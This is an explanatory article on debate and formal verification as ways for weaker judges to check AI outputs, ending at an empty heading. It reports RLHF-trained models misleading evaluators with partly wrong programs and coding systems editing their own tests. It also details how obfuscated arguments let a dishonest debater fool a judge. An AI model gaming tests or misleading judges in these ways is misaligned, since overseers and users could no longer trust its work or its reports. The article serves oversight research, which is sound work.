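# Debate and Formal Verification for Checking AI Outputs: What Formalisation Can and Cannot Do

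## Checking work that is too hard to judge directly

Debate and formal verification are two ways to check an AI system's output when the people who rely on it cannot judge it themselves. In a debate, one AI defends an answer, another AI attacks it, and a judge weaker than both decides which side won. In formal verification, the answer comes with a proof that it meets a written requirement, and a computer program checks the proof step by step.

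Such methods are needed because developers train language models using judgements of their output. A model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate samples of the model's output, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and the first model is trained to produce output that the second scores highly. Companies later rely on similar judgements when deciding whether to release the model, as do customers when deciding whether to act on a report it wrote. Here, *judge* means whoever makes these judgements, whether a person or a weaker model in a person's place. If the judge cannot tell good work from bad, training rewards the wrong things and users trust the wrong outputs.

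In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write short programs. They paid human evaluators to judge whether the outputs were correct, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. After RLHF, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, depending on the set-up, while the share that were correct barely changed. In one version of the reading task, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than guessing between the two possible answers. Approval of the programs rose because the model learned to write partly wrong programs that passed the evaluators' tests. The researchers had rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests, since evaluators in a pilot had relied on two or three easy test cases per program. The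 models were small even for 2024, and the evaluators had minutes where a real reviewer might have hours, so we can infer little about current systems from the exact figures. But nobody had instructed the models to mislead anyone, and the training followed common practice.

*Reward hacking* means scoring well by exploiting errors in the scoring, without doing the task. The scorer need not be human. For example, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) mentions coding systems that edit their own test cases so that the tests always pass. Reward hacking is called *judge hacking* when the scorer is a judge.

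Judges also miss errors that a model hasn't been trained to hide. *EduPanel* (2026) planted mistakes in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to review the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted mistakes and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Judges miss errors partly because of what they look at. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a model can supply without being right. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that supervision also breaks down when a system acts faster than a person can review, even if the person has the expertise.

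*Scalable oversight* refers to methods by which a weaker overseer can correctly judge or train a more capable AI system. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the term meant making good use of limited human supervision in 2016, but by 2022 it meant supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. According to the same paper, there is no known documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. However, at least one related method is in use. Li and colleagues point to large-scale training for mathematics in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises that criticism.

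### Finding an answer and checking it

Scalable oversight depends on answers being easier to check than to find. Suppose someone wants to write 8,633 as a product of two smaller whole numbers. With pencil and paper, they might try dividing by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), and would succeed only at the twenty-fourth, 89. Someone else who is given the answer, 89 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication, without trusting the first person or knowing how they found the factors.

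The gap between the work of finding a number's factors and the work of checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors of a 270-digit number that had stood as a public challenge. Weis found them with Anthropic's model Claude. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), the search took ten days and would have taken a single graphics processor about 30 years. Any laptop can check the answer in a fraction of a second by multiplying the factors.

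Nobody knows how general the gap between solving and checking is. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. It was still open in late November 2026, when *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reported that two AI companies had proved an algebraic counterpart. Checking can also be as hard as producing an answer, or harder. For example, 8,641 has no factors except itself and 1, but a checker given that claim has nothing to multiply and must either repeat the search or ask for more elaborate evidence. Much professional work is like this. An AI system can write a forty-page review of the research on a drug in minutes, and a specialist might need weeks to confirm that it leaves out nothing important. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports a finding that human oversight scales worst on tasks that are easy to perform and hard to verify.

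Debate and proof can both be understood as ways to check work that is too hard to judge directly. Each requires the AI system to provide something easier to check than the answer alone.

### Specifications, proofs and proof checkers

A *formal specification* states what an output or a system must satisfy, in a logical language with exact rules of meaning. A *proof* is a chain of steps from agreed axioms to the statement being proved, where each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. A machine can check a proof because checking takes no ingenuity, even if finding it might take a great deal.

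A machine can check a proof that mathematicians cannot follow. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He produced it with Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing machine-checkable proofs. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that mathematicians cannot follow it. Yet one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Trust in the result rests on more than one program. Lean has a *kernel*, a small component that must approve every proof, and its developers recommend running several outside checkers as well. *Riemann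 con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that a bug in one would probably not recur in another.

People still had to judge whether the sentence at the end of those 17 million lines was the Riemann hypothesis. In their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) treated this question separately from the validity of the proof. Experts had already vetted a short formal version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

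Engineers call the two sides of this division *verification*, which means checking whether a system meets its specification, and *validation*, which means checking whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the people concerned. A proof checker can settle only the verification question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by more than a hundred researchers and officials, phrases the two questions as "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?".

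### A sorting function and a statistical study

Two examples make the difference between the methods concrete. One is a function that sorts a list of numbers. Its specification has two clauses. If the function turns an input list into the output $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$, then

- $s_i \le s_{i+1}$ for every $i$ from 1 to $n-1$, and
- the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

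Both clauses are necessary, because a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy the first. Specifications for other small functions are about as short. Lean's website shows one for a function that searches a sorted list. The specification is that if the function reports that a number is absent, then no position in the range it searched holds that number.

In the other example, from Li and colleagues, an AI agent (a system that carries out many-step tasks on its own) receives a question in quantitative social science and delivers a finished study, with data, code and a written paper. Suppose the question is whether a tutoring scheme raised exam marks. The request will be loose, and the agent will face many decisions with several defensible answers, such as which pupils to compare and what to do about missing records. The study must also meet requirements that nobody thinks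 to state. For example, Li and colleagues describe an agent that calculates results for hundreds of subgroups and then builds the paper around the most surprising one. Even if the scheme did nothing, about ten of 200 independent subgroups would look statistically significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. A reader of the paper would see one striking result and wouldn't know that the agent had tested 199 other subgroups.

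In a debate about the sorting function, the attacking AI would name a list on which the function fails, and the judge would only have to run the function on that list. To check the function by proof, an AI would write a proof that the output satisfies both clauses for every possible input, and a proof checker would verify it. In a debate about the study, the defender would break the study's conclusion into supporting claims and the attacker would dispute one of them. They would continue until they reached a point small enough for a person to settle, such as whether the agent's logs show other subgroup analyses. A proof about the study could establish that the code computes the statistic defined in a formal specification, but how much of "a sound study" that covers would depend on what the specification's writer included.

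### What "formalisation" refers to

Arguments about whether formalisation can help with AI systems often run together three different things that one might formalise.

One option is to formalise the task by specifying in logic what makes an output good, as the two clauses do for sorting. For the tutoring study, somebody would have to define in logic what counts as a fair comparison and an honest choice of analysis.

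The checking procedure can also be formalised. A debate protocol sets rules for who speaks when, what each side may claim and how the judge decides, and those rules can be exact even if the subject of the debate is not. Li and colleagues represent human judgement as a black box that answers yes-or-no questions, usually called an *oracle*, and prove which kinds of claim an honest debater can successfully defend. They assume the oracle answers small questions correctly and work out what follows for large ones, without defining what makes a study good.

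The last is the world in which the output acts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The earlier *Singapore Consensus* (2025) lists candidates ranging from probabilistic models of cause and effect to simplified versions of physical law, and says they are still challenging to construct. Sorting hardly needs one, because the relevant world is little more than the computer that runs the function. The study needs one if the aim is to prove something about its consequences. A proof that expanding the tutoring scheme would leave no group of pupils worse off would need a formal account of pupils, teachers and schools. The *Singapore Consensus* says that formal verification gives a complete guarantee "given specified assumptions", and a world model is a very large assumption, so the proof would be only as good as that account.

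A person can think it is hopeless to model a school system formally and still accept both a proof that a sorting function works and a theorem about debate.

### Four positions

Supporters of debate hold that when two capable systems argue against each other, a weaker judge can reach the right answer even on tasks that nobody knows how to specify. Geoffrey Irving and co-authors proposed the method in 2018. Li and colleagues are among those developing its theory, while others have tested it on people and language models. Julian Michael, who has run some of these experiments, argues in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that developers should invest as heavily in debate as they now do in RLHF.

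Supporters of machine-checked proof, many of whom build or use proof assistants, want evidence that does not depend on anyone's judgement or on trust in whoever produced the answer. De Moura (2025), who created Lean, notes that users need not trust even Lean's own checker, since they can export a proof and write a checker themselves. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says this is what allows researchers to trust AI-generated mathematics. A more ambitious group, which the 2025 *Singapore Consensus* associates with David Dalrymple and co-authors, hopes to build whole AI systems that provably meet their specifications, or meet them with a guaranteed probability.

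Sceptics argue that formalisation leaves out what matters, because the hard part of most tasks is knowing what one wants, and a proof about the wrong requirement is of little use. Some computer scientists and philosophers raised this kind of objection to program verification in the 1970s and 1980s. Some people who are not sceptics overall share these concerns. Michael, for example, supports debate but describes a "specification gap" between what a person asks for and what that person has in mind, and says that oversight methods such as debate do not by themselves close it.

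The remaining position is that the two methods should be combined, with proof used for the parts of a task that have a clear specification and debate for the rest, including whether the specification is the right one. People trained in systems engineering tend to divide the work roughly this way. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus*, which borrows their vocabulary, lists both validation and verification among the requirements for assuring an AI system, though it does not prescribe debate for validation. For the tutoring study, the combination might mean a machine-checked proof that the code computes the stated estimate, and a debate over whether that estimate answers the question about exam marks.

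## The case for debate and the problem of obfuscated arguments

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose training AI systems through a debate game with two AI players, Alice and Bob, and a human judge.

1. Both players see a question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
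5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each player only for winning.

The same model can play both sides, which keeps the players equally strong. After training, users can take the model's opening answer and skip the debate.

The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it. If so, a player who lies will tend to lose to an equally capable opponent, and training will push both players towards the truth. Otherwise, the same training could produce skilled persuaders. The researchers expected the assumption to hold in some settings but not others, and thought that only experiments could settle the question.

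### One path through the arguments

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge at first prefers Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They go on until one player has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

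A complete case for Alaska would have to cover every other destination, every point for and against each, and every reply to those points. These form a tree with too many branches for anyone to read. The debate follows a single path down it. Each player picks the branch that most damages the opponent's case, so if Alice's answer survives, the judge has some reason to think it would have survived on the other branches too. This works only if players can't switch branches. If Alice responded to "Bali" by proposing Hawaii instead, she would lose, because she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska.

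A path can also end in a claim that the judge can check directly, even if the original question was far too big. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues illustrate this in *Writeup* with a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. There are eight, but the dishonest player says nine. Asked to break this down, the dishonest player says that five of them are no greater than 10. The honest player knows that there are only four, so the debate moves to that half of the range. The dishonest player then says that there are two primes from 6 to 10. The judge now has five numbers to check, and only 7 is prime. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the primes up to a billion would take about 30 rounds.

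### What a weak judge could decide in principle

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, to ask how far this could go. They replaced the human judge with a program $H$ that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Theorists usually treat this as the standard for a practical computation.

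A judge working alone can answer a question $q$ only by computing $H(q)$. The yes-or-no problems such a judge can decide make up the class P.

Now suppose the judge has one adviser, who may supply a piece of evidence $x$. The judge accepts if $H(q,x)$ is true, so the judge can confirm any statement of the form "there exists an $x$ such that $H(q,x)$", written $\exists x\, H(q,x)$. These problems make up NP. For example, the adviser can show that 8,633 has a factor other than itself and 1 by naming 89.

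No adviser can do the same for the claim that 8,641 has no such factor, because that claim covers every smaller number above 1. An opponent makes it possible to test the claim. Alice makes it, and Bob may try to refute it by naming a factor. If Bob would certainly have found a factor had there been one, his failure to name one shows that Alice is right.

Longer debates correspond to statements in which "there exists" ($\exists$) and "for all" ($\forall$) alternate. Take this one, in which each variable is either 0 or 1:

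$$\exists x\;\forall y\;\exists z:\quad (x=1 \text{ or } y=1)\ \text{ and }\ y\neq z$$

Alice says it is true, and Bob says it is false. Alice chooses the values after "there exists" and Bob those after "for all", in the order written. Alice should start with $x=1$, which makes the part in brackets true whatever Bob does. Bob then picks $y$, Alice picks the opposite value for $z$, and she wins. If she had started with $x=0$, Bob could have won with $y=0$. If the order were changed so that Alice chose $z$ before Bob chose $y$, the statement would be false, and Bob would win by copying her $z$. Whoever is right can win however the other plays.

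The judge only has to put the three chosen values into the formula and see whether it holds. A judge could try all eight combinations of three variables without any help, but 300 variables have about $2\times10^{90}$ combinations, and the judge still has to check only the chosen one.

If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play lets the judge decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger. Debate solves these problems by the same halving as in the prime example. Suppose Alice reports the result of a computation with $2^k$ steps. She states what the computer's memory held halfway through ("there exists a midpoint"), and Bob chooses which half to dispute ("for all halves"). After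 $k$ rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. A computation of about a million steps takes 20 rounds.

The judge can decide a debate by reading only a small part of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which Alice writes out the result of every elementary step and Bob points to one he says is wrong. If there are about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more to check it, one for the step's result and one for each of its two inputs.

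These results all assume that the players have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting example, the honest player has to know how many primes each half contains, and in the formula with 300 variables, Alice has to know which opening move wins. Irving and colleagues called the results analogies and did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. But the results led them to hope that the ability of the models and the people training them, rather than the ability of the judge, would limit what debate could achieve.

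### The 2018 image experiment

The language models of 2018 could not hold a serious debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network to act as the judge by recognising a digit from a few of its non-blank pixels. Shown six pixels chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. A judge trained on four pixels was right 48.2% of the time.

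Both players could see the whole picture. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, which it had to name at the start. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, and the winner was the player whose digit the judge then rated more likely. The researchers counted a picture as a win for the honest player only if that player could beat all nine possible false digits. The honest player won on 88.9% of pictures with six pixels and on 85.2% with four. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit and could win by getting the judge to name any wrong one, the honest player's rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

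So a judge that sees almost nothing can do much better when two opponents choose what it sees. However, the players could select misleading pixels but could not fake one, whereas someone arguing in words can make false claims. The players also found their moves by searching thousands of possible continuations with full access to the judge, so the experiment did not test whether training would produce honest debaters. Later experiments tested debate with language models.

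### Tasks that nobody can specify

Everybody agrees on what makes an answer about pixels or primes correct, but supporters of debate are more interested in tasks where nobody can write the criteria down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts laws or contracts. The meaning of a clause ultimately depends on human judgement. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage needs to be right, but experts cannot read in full every draft that a model produces in training.

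Their solution is to treat human judgement as a black-box oracle. Alice writes out her reasoning in steps that a person could judge, Bob points to one he thinks is wrong, and a person judges that step alone. The amount of human judgement needed stays the same however long the contract is.

Earlier work on *interactive proofs* showed how one powerful prover can convince a weak checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. But those methods require a mathematically exact definition of the task, and the main theorems become false once the computation includes a black box. Debate avoids this problem by making two provers compete, which is a reason to prefer it for tasks that depend on human judgement.

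*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a debate might narrow. One AI submits a large change to some software. Its opponent says that a particular function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes one step, which calls a library (a package of ready-made code). The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the version in use differs from the one documented. The judge can look up the version number in a minute, without understanding the rest of the code.

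This argument is about how much human judgement a debate needs, but the judge still has to get the last step right. Irving and colleagues worried that people might reject a true statement because it contradicts what they already believe, and that some conclusions depend on weighing many pieces of evidence together or on concepts the judge lacks. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of debate on mathematical problems, also cautions that plausible but wrong arguments may be much harder to spot in subjective domains.

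### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A judge who answers every small question correctly can still reach the wrong verdict if nobody leads the judge to the right question. A team at OpenAI ran into this problem when it tried debate with people in place of AI systems. Two debaters who understood a physics puzzle argued over it in front of a judge who did not, and one debater was assigned to defend a wrong answer. One puzzle was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

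At first, dishonest debaters got away with evasion and ambiguity. The team responded with stricter rules. One rule let a debater quote answers from a copy of the opponent that had not seen the rest of the debate; when the debaters were people, a teammate stood in for the copy. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a problem that no rule change had fixed. A dishonest debater could often give an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument containing a fatal error that neither debater could locate.

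The clearest example comes from factoring. Let $N$ be the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that $N$ is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and neither player can find them. Alice nevertheless defends the claim that $N$ is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so she divides the numbers from 2 to $\sqrt N$ into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of $N$. Exactly one of these 100 claims is false. Bob knows this, but neither he nor Alice knows which one it is.

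If Bob picks a claim at random, he finds the false one 1 time in 100. Even then, the claim covers a range too large to search, so Alice divides it into 100 again, and his chance of still being on the right path falls to 1 in 10,000. To be sure of catching her, he would have to examine every range. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, this removes the whole advantage of following a single path. Under the rules the OpenAI team was using, an argument stood if the opponent could not show a flaw in it, so Alice would win.

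Rejecting any long argument that the opponent insists contains an error doesn't solve the problem, because a dishonest Bob can say the same about a correct argument. Suppose the judge thinks an argument is equally likely to have 100 true steps or 99 true steps and a false one. The judge checks a random step and finds it true. This was certain to happen if the argument is sound and 99% likely if it isn't, so the probability that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to 50.3%. Even if the judge checks 50 different steps and finds no error, the probability rises only to 67%. Liars can therefore prove falsehoods if judges accept such arguments, and defeat any truth that needs a long argument if judges reject them.

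In the factoring case, Bob might explain that finding factors is far harder than testing whether a number is prime, so his failure to name one means little. Barnes and Christiano accept this and do not think the example would defeat debate. The physics puzzles worried them more, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for every puzzle they were studying, and an honest debater often had no explanation comparable to Bob's. An expert might sense that the other side had set the problem up suspiciously, but only from experience with many similar problems, and the basis for that suspicion is hard to convey to a layperson. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument expanded.

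The evidence is limited because Barnes and Christiano had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts, who might have found the flaws. But they also gave a general method for producing such arguments, which makes the problem less likely to be specific to their puzzles. To defend a false claim $F$, a debater chooses a statement $A$ that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "$A$" and "if $A$ then $F$". Exactly one of these is false. If $A$ is true, the second must be false, because $F$ is. Someone who doesn't know whether $A$ is true can't tell which one is false. The debater can then split each claim again in a similar way without adding errors. Seven rounds of splitting produce 128 claims, exactly one of which is false.

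### Why the PSPACE result does not help

With unlimited computing power, Bob would factor $N$ and point to the false claim. The PSPACE theorem assumes he has this power, so obfuscated arguments cannot arise in its setting. The theorem shows that whoever is right has a winning strategy, but not that a real system could find it.

Without that assumption, debate can in theory check far fewer claims. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. These are roughly the claims for which Alice could write out a complete argument of manageable length that a checker using random numbers could verify. MA is close to NP, the class of claims a judge could already check with one adviser and no opponent.

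More capable models would not necessarily solve this. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) think it unlikely that any AI system will solve the hardest cases of the hardest problems in NP, let alone PSPACE, because all physically possible computers seem to be subject to the same basic limits on efficiency. They suggest that an AI system that appears to solve such problems has probably learned something about the cases that come up in practice.

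Barnes and Christiano thought debate could check step-by-step reasoning but was poorly suited to knowledge that comes from seeing patterns in large amounts of data. If they are right, debate is weakest where AI systems could be most useful. In their view, experts can justifiably be 90% confident about far more things than they could prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time. A model in that position may be right about the answer, and right that its opponent's argument is wrong, but still be unable to find the error.

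They thought debate could still work if checking random steps would probably reveal a flaw, either because the argument is short or because its conclusion could be wrong only if many steps were. For example, suppose the conclusion of a 100-step argument could be false only if at least 20 steps were false. If the conclusion was false, checking ten random steps would find an error about nine times in ten. Later protocols have built on this idea. But Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments that are short or robust enough.

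## Debate protocols with proved guarantees and what the theorems assume

Since 2023, theorists have designed three debate protocols that do not need debaters with unlimited computing power, and have proved that an honest debater can win under stated conditions. In all three, Alice defends an answer, Bob looks for errors, and a person, represented in the theorems by the human-judgement oracle, settles one small question at the end. The protocols differ mainly in how they deal with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find.

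### Writing out every step

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *doubly-efficient debate* for checking long contracts. Alice writes out every step, and a person judges only the step that Bob disputes. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater does little more work than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge does far less.

The simplest version of the theorem assumes that the judge always gives the same answer to the same question. If a full check of the argument would take $T$ steps, an honest debater can win every time with work of order $T\log T$, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge answers a fixed number of questions.

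Obfuscation fails here because Bob can check all the steps himself in about the time Alice took to write them. To defend the claim that 8,641 is prime, she would write out a division by each of the 24 primes up to its square root, and Bob would check all 24. For a 600-digit number, she would need to write out more divisions than any computer could perform, so she could not make this argument.

This is also the protocol's main weakness. A model that has written a large piece of software would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The theorem covers problems whose solutions a person with unlimited patience could confirm by reading everything, but not conclusions that a model reaches in a way it can't write out.

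People also disagree with each other, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a second version of their theorem for an oracle whose answers vary. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn and asks for a review that leaves out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves one out and claims that three-quarters of people would agree it is flawed. If Bob disputes this, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three-quarters. Under this protocol, the side with the right answer wins at least 60% of debates, and repeating the debate raises that figure.

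This version needs an extra assumption. If people's probability of saying "yes" to each question shifted by one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most $K$ points. The number of ratings needed grows with $K^2$ but not with the length of the argument. Even for $K=1$, the protocol in the paper calls for about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because it measures opinion to within a sixth of a percentage point. A tighter analysis could probably reduce this, but the theorem describes how the number of ratings grows and is little help in setting a budget. The researchers also proved this version in Lean, mainly to learn the language. Their Lean proof has different constants from the paper, and they advise readers to trust the Lean ones.

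### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* in June 2025. In this protocol, Alice can break a claim down without writing out every subclaim beneath it, and Bob no longer has to find her error.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states how likely he thinks "yes" is.
2. Alice splits the question into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely each combination of them is.
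4. Alice picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the last three steps on that sub-claim until they reach something a person can judge.

Alice earns points by exposing inconsistencies in Bob's probabilities. Suppose Bob gave a sub-claim a 90% chance of being true, but his probabilities for its parts imply only 60%. Alice gains points in proportion to the gap if she had said 90% was too high, and loses the same amount if she had said it was too low. In the last round, the person's answer replaces Bob's new estimate.

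The factoring example shows why this helps. Bob knows that exactly one of Alice's 100 ranges contains a factor, but he doesn't know which, so he gives each of her claims a 99% chance of being true. This is consistent with his estimate that her number is not prime. Alice has to find a range for which 99% is wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is either. If she picks ranges at random and says "too low", she gains 1 point 99 times in 100 and loses 99 points the other time, so she gains nothing on average.

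Under the theorem, an honest Alice can secure a minimum payoff whatever Bob does, provided she can answer every sub-claim she produces and her arguments are stable in a sense explained below. For any Alice who is sometimes wrong, there is a Bob with not much more computing power than hers who can limit her average payoff to roughly that minimum multiplied by the fraction of questions she gets right. With three rounds of splitting and a stability measure $\rho$ of 4, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256 of a point per debate. An Alice who is right on 90% of questions earns at most nine-tenths of that, plus a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more, so training would have to pick up a small difference in payoff.

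*Stability* limits how much small errors in the sub-claims can add up. A decomposition is $\rho$-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$ whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. An argument with 100 steps that must all be true has $\rho=100$. If exactly one step is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step is wrong with probability 1% but the conclusion is always wrong. A dishonest Bob could attack a sound argument of this kind by doubting each step slightly, and Alice would gain too little from each error to beat him.

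The protocol therefore rejects true claims for which Alice has only unstable arguments, but it does not let her win with a false claim. This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety.

The general guarantee is practical only for very small splits, because the bound on Bob's work contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims in each split. With ten sub-claims, this factor is about a billion. The proof also shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no way to train him. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody would have.

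The original main theorem also wrongly defined stability using conditional probabilities (how likely one sub-claim is, given the others) instead of each sub-claim's own probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version includes the correction.

### Checking a random sub-claim

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published another protocol in October 2026. It lets Bob rely on random checks but penalises Alice for arguments in which random checks are unlikely to find an error.

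1. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims and says which are true. A rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote, must turn her answers into the conclusion she is defending.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and they repeat the process on it.
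4. When they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge, Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

Li and colleagues give the example of a statistical assumption that everyone agrees to accept if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says 66 support the assumption when at most 49 do. At least 17 of her 66 claims are then false, so if Bob picks one at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 1 in 4, of finding a false one. Ten independent picks would find at least one about 95% of the time.

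Now suppose Alice says 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A single false claim would overturn the majority, and one random pick would find it only 1 time in 50. To be certain, Bob would have to check all 50 papers. Under the protocol, he can object that the argument is too fragile, and Alice then loses even if all 50 papers do support her.

The measure of sensitivity is *fractional block sensitivity*. Give each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i$ of at least zero. The weights must be large enough that every set of sub-claims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity $\rho$ is the smallest total that makes this possible:

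$$\rho=\min\sum_i t_i\quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every such set } B.$$

When Alice claims 66 papers, reversing any 17 of them changes the result, so each gets a weight of 1/17 and $\rho$ is 66/17, or about 3.9. (Li and colleagues use exact fractions of a large literature, which gives 4.) When she claims 50, reversing any one of them changes the result, so each gets a weight of 1 and $\rho$ is 50. This $\rho$ is the same quantity as in $\rho$-stability, so the two protocols cover the same arguments.

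Bob picks sub-claim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. If Alice's conclusion is false, reversing all her false answers would change it, so those answers form one of the sets $B$ and have a total weight of at least 1. Bob therefore picks a false answer with probability at least $1/\rho$, without needing any idea which answers are false.

If Alice splits claims $d$ times, the chance that Bob follows a false claim all the way down is at least $1/\rho^d$, so the number of debates needed to catch her is of order $\rho^d$. Checking everything would mean looking at $q^d$ claims. With $\rho=4$, $q=99$ and $d=3$, the comparison is between

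$$\rho^d=4^3=64\qquad\text{and}\qquad q^d=99^3=970{,}299.$$

About 190 debates, each ending in one human judgement, would catch a false answer 95% of the time. If Alice could use arguments like the one with 50 papers, $\rho^d$ would be 125,000. If all 99 sub-claims had to be true, $\rho$ would be 99 and there would be no saving. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same question with one human judgement, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 claims.

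### How strong the guarantees are

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it works whatever the opponent does. An honest Alice with a suitable argument beats every Bob, and a Bob who follows the sampling rule has at least a fixed chance of catching any Alice who is wrong.

Prover-estimator debate offers only a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. For each dishonest Alice there is a Bob who can beat her, but a different Alice may require a different Bob. This makes training harder, because Bob has to adapt as Alice changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

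Prover-estimator debate also has only an average-case guarantee, which covers accuracy over a distribution of questions. If one question in 10,000 asks whether a company's safety tests have a loophole, Alice could answer every such question wrongly and still be 99.99% accurate. The protocol of Li and colleagues has a worst-case guarantee, which applies to each question separately but can be weak for a single debate. In the example with $\rho^d=64$, a dishonest Alice might win 63 debates out of 64, so the debate must be repeated to make catching her likely.

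Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do much better without further assumptions. Suppose a checker sees Alice's entire breakdown of the claim and may put $m$ questions to the oracle. For any such checker, some set of bottom-level answers would reverse the conclusion, but the checker is unlikely to examine them. The chance of accepting the claim can therefore differ by at most $m/\rho^d$ between a case where it is true and one where it is false. When $\rho^d$ is 64, a checker needs at least 58 answers to be right 95% of the time in both cases. The protocol uses about 190, which is of the same order. The bound also applies to doubly-efficient debate, in which Bob does nearly all the checking, because the 58 answers include judgements that Bob works out himself by predicting what a person would say.

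### How much the judge has to read

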